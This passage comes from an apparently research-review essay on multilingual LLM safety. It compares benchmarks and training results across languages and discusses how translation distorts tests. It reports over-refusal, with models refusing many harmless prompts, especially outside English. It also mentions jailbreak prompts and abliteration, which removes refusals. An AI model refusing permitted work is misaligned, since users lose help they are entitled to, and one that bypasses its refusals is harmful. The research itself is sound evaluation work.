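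Language may also help a model recall local facts when the place is already clear. *CARE* (2025) found that models generally answered culture-specific questions better in the local language than in English translation, especially for Chinese, though at least some of the questions named the country. But the local language isn't always better. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) hid local taboos in ordinary requests, such as a plan to give chrysanthemums, which signify death in France, as a thank-you present. Models noticed the taboo more often in English than in the local language for countries with non-European languages, but less often for countries with European ones.

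*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) separates the effects of language and place on safety. It uses 670 harmful requests, each written in four versions that combine English or Korean with American or Korean institutions and places. With the setting held fixed, replies were generally less harmful in Korean than in English, though in some models a Korean setting partly cancelled this effect. When the team removed the jailbreak tactics and asked directly, Korean replies were only slightly less harmful in closed models and were more harmful in open ones. Much of the original difference may therefore have come from jailbreaks that worked less well in translation. Any remaining difference between two versions with the same meaning and setting is hard to justify by local knowledge, so language does look like a nuisance attribute here.

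### Global and local harms

*The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to train models against both general and culturally specific harms. Native speakers wrote about 900 harmful prompts in each of eight languages and marked each one as global or local. People anywhere would recognise a global harm, such as a question about a method of suicide. Recognising a local harm requires cultural or historical context. For example, one Filipino question implied that the Badjao, an indigenous group, shouldn't receive an education. About a third of the 7,419 prompts were local, with the share ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino.

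The team then trained Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model, in six of the languages. Safety examples made up 15% of the training data. The table gives the share of harmful replies after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The starting rates are calculated from the published reductions.

| Safety examples | Harmful replies, local prompts | Harmful replies, global prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | about 26% | about 36% |
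| Global harms only | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| Local harms only | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Both | 10.6% | 12.9% |

Training on one kind of harm clearly helped with the other, so local harms may not need an entirely separate method. Local examples alone worked better than both kinds together, which is harder to explain and may reflect some other difference between the training sets. In French, local harm increased even though total harm fell. The true rates are probably higher than those in the table. On a sample of prompts, human annotators rated 30.5% of the replies from the model trained on both kinds as harmful, while GPT-4 flagged 14.4%.

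Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025), in *IndoSafety*, studied one country, Indonesia, in more detail. They translated general safety prompts into Indonesian and adapted them to the country, for example by replacing "social security number" with the Indonesian equivalent. They then added 1,042 prompts on subjects such as local religions, disputed history, separatism and the supernatural. They wrote 321 of these by hand, generated the rest with a language model and checked them manually. For the main test, native speakers corrected translations of 500 prompts into colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau.

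The team fine-tuned Sailor2 8B, the least safe of the ten models they tested, on 2,014 other prompts with safe answers, all in formal Indonesian. The table shows the share of unsafe replies, calculated from the published counts.

| Test language | General prompts, before and after | Indonesia-specific prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Formal Indonesian | 38.2% and 6.4% | 46.3% and 8.9% |
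| Colloquial Indonesian | 29.4% and 6.4% | 43.1% and 4.1% |
| Javanese | 36.1% and 8.0% | 48.8% and 12.2% |
| Sundanese | 32.9% and 8.0% | 43.9% and 12.2% |

Safety training in one language therefore carried over to Javanese and Sundanese without erasure, even for local harms. This supports the reply to the objection, because the language changed while the country and its sensitivities stayed the same. But it doesn't show that Indonesian safety rules should apply to every language. Under the guidelines, for instance, a model should refuse to advocate regional separatism, but many other countries treat such advocacy as ordinary political speech.

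Azmi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test for oversensitivity, so Sailor2 could have started refusing harmless questions about religion or history even though its scores on Indonesian knowledge tests barely changed. The guidelines call for answers about disputed history that explain there are several interpretations, so a refusal would count as safe without being the best answer.

Lack of local knowledge can also be a bigger problem than language. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested moderation models on prompts in English and seven Southeast Asian languages, and scored them out of 100 for flagging harmful prompts without flagging safe ones. On general prompts, GPT-4o scored 94.9 in English and 92.3 in the other languages. On requests to write culturally harmful content, it scored 65.2 in English and 59.7 in the other languages. If erasing language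 identity closed that gap completely, the score in the other languages would rise by only 5.5 points, to 65.2.

The two sets of prompts aren't fully comparable, because this score tends to be lower when harmful prompts are rarer, and the cultural set has more borderline cases that count as safe. Some of those cases have no agreed answer even locally. For example, annotators disagreed about whether criticism of Thailand's royal family was safe.

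### The cost of safety training in each language

Safety training can also make harmless answers less useful, and by different amounts in different languages. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared four open models with copies whose refusals had been disabled by abliteration. Both versions answered 300 harmless prompts per language that sounded dangerous, taken from XSTest and two similar collections, OR-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. GPT-5-mini then judged which answer was more helpful. The Safety Cost for language $\ell$ is

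$$\text{Cost}_\ell = P(\text{abliterated model's answer preferred}\mid \ell)$$

At 50%, the two versions do equally well. The table gives each model's average performance loss over the three collections, then the safety-trained version's false refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard, which has the most borderline prompts.

| Language | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.1%, 10% | 28.4%, 12% | 17.5%, 22% |
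| Chinese | 44.1%, 10% | 34.0%, 25% | 33.6%, 37% |
| French | 60.4%, 33% | 38.6%, 23% | 32.0%, 46% |
| Vietnamese | 51.9%, 19% | 40.0%, 26% | 37.6%, 53% |
| Arabic | 54.7%, 14% | 41.4%, 25% | 36.9%, 46% |
| Korean | 53.9%, 11% | 40.6%, 25% | 37.6%, 33% |
| Thai | 48.9%, 7% | 40.9%, 16% | 38.6%, 41% |
| Ukrainian | 56.1%, 19% | 41.2%, 39% | 44.7%, 52% |

The harm was largest for Ukrainian in Gemma and nearly the largest in Qwen2.5. In Llama it was largest for French, so scarce training data can't be the whole explanation. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found far more false refusals in Spanish when models were asked to remove the hate from hateful text. Text length didn't explain the difference, and the paper suggests idioms or informal language as likelier causes.

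"Cost" is a slightly misleading term for Qwen2.5 and Gemma. Their average cost was below 50% in every language, which means the judge preferred the safety-trained version overall, but by much less outside English. To check whether abliteration had simply damaged English more, Yoon and colleagues looked at ordinary prompts that don't sound dangerous. On these, Gemma's average gap between English and five other languages shrank from 19.3 points to 6.2, and Qwen2.5's from 10.9 to about zero, so the gap seems to come mostly from prompts that resemble harmful ones.

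Refusals explained most of the drop on OR-Bench-Hard but much less of it on the other two collections. When both versions answered, the judge most often preferred one because it gave more practical detail or covered more of the question. Longer answers accounted for some of the gap. Among answers of similar length, the gap was 13.3 points for Gemma and 8.0 for Qwen2.5.

For the fourth model, Qwen3 32B, the drawback was larger in English than in the other languages. Yoon and colleagues' figures offer little support for their conclusion that its safety training often failed to take effect outside English. The safety-trained model gave unsafe answers to 6.7% of harmful prompts in English and to between 3.5% and 10.2% in the five other languages.

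The researchers also trained two versions of Qwen3 8B from the same base model, both on 60,000 multilingual instructions. They then trained one on 20,000 more ordinary examples and the other on 20,000 English safety examples. The measure of helpfulness lost to the safety data was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% in four other languages, which means that only the English answers became less helpful on balance. If erasing language identity made English safety training transfer fully to other languages, this loss of helpfulness would probably transfer too.

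### When equal refusal rates are misleading

A model can appear to have become language-invariant when it has only started refusing more. The table shows an invented model before safety training and three possible outcomes afterward.

| Outcome | Harmful refused, English and Swahili | Harmless refused, English and Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 95% and 40% | 5% and 10% |
| More refusals everywhere | 97% and 97% | 60% and 60% |
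| More refusals in Swahili only | 95% and 95% | 5% and 60% |
| Better recognition of harm | 95% and 92% | 5% and 8% |

A study needs to report the rates of attack success and false refusals in both English and Swahili, not just the differences between the languages. Attack success alone makes the last outcome look like the worst of the three, because it is the least safe in Swahili and the only one with a gap between the languages. Measuring false refusals only in English would expose the first outcome but not the second. Comparing false refusals between languages would miss the first outcome, which has no gap in false refusals either.

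Models can also give irrelevant or incoherent replies, which are neither successful attacks nor refusals. Choi and colleagues wrote jailbreak prompts about crimes and conflicts specific to ten countries and counted these replies separately. Among 27 models built for particular countries, those with lower attack success rates tended to give more of them (a correlation of −0.81). Some negative correlation is inevitable, because a reply can't be both a successful attack and irrelevant. But the paper singles out seven models with attack success rates below 35%, and four of them gave more irrelevant or incoherent replies than refusals.

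The same happens with harmless prompts. *TukaBench* (2026), a test in English and African languages, found that models often refused close to half of the harmless prompts, and that off-target replies were more common in the African languages than in English. A refusal rate doesn't count off-target replies, so researchers should report how often a model refuses, gives a usable answer in the user's language, or does neither, for both harmful and harmless prompts in each language.

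### Tests translated from English

Most of the safety tests in this field, including MultiJail and PolyRefuse, are translations of English prompts, so they favour methods that treat translations as equivalent. For example, the consistency loss trains a model to represent translations alike, and a translated test then measures whether the model treats them alike. If the method also erased a distinction that matters only in Javanese, no prompt in the test could reveal it. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of the field, notes that some harms often change meaning in translation, so safety systems miss them.

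Translation can also distort measurements of false refusal. Half of the XSTest prompts that Yoon and colleagues used rely on English words with two meanings or on figures of speech. For example, a natural German translation of a question about how to blow up a balloon uses *aufblasen*, which means to inflate and has no link to explosives. The German prompt then no longer tests whether the model overreacts to an alarming phrase, so false refusals look rarer in German. A translation with *sprengen* would ask how to demolish the balloon with explosives, which would make false refusals look more common. Native speakers rated the study's Korean and Chinese translations highly for preserving meaning, but a faithful translation removes the double meaning.

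Prompts that native speakers write from scratch avoid these problems but are harder to compare between languages. If a model refuses fewer harmful prompts in Thai than in Korean, the Thai prompts may simply be subtler. Oppong and colleagues localised prompts for African languages but kept them linked to the English originals. Lee and colleagues went further: they varied language and setting separately and paired every harmful request with a harmless one. Tasawong and colleagues had native speakers write safe and unsafe prompts on the same local topics, each with an English version. A method that erased language identity but kept local meaning should do well on both the harmful and the harmless prompts, while one that only taught a model to refuse alarming topics would fail on the harmless ones.
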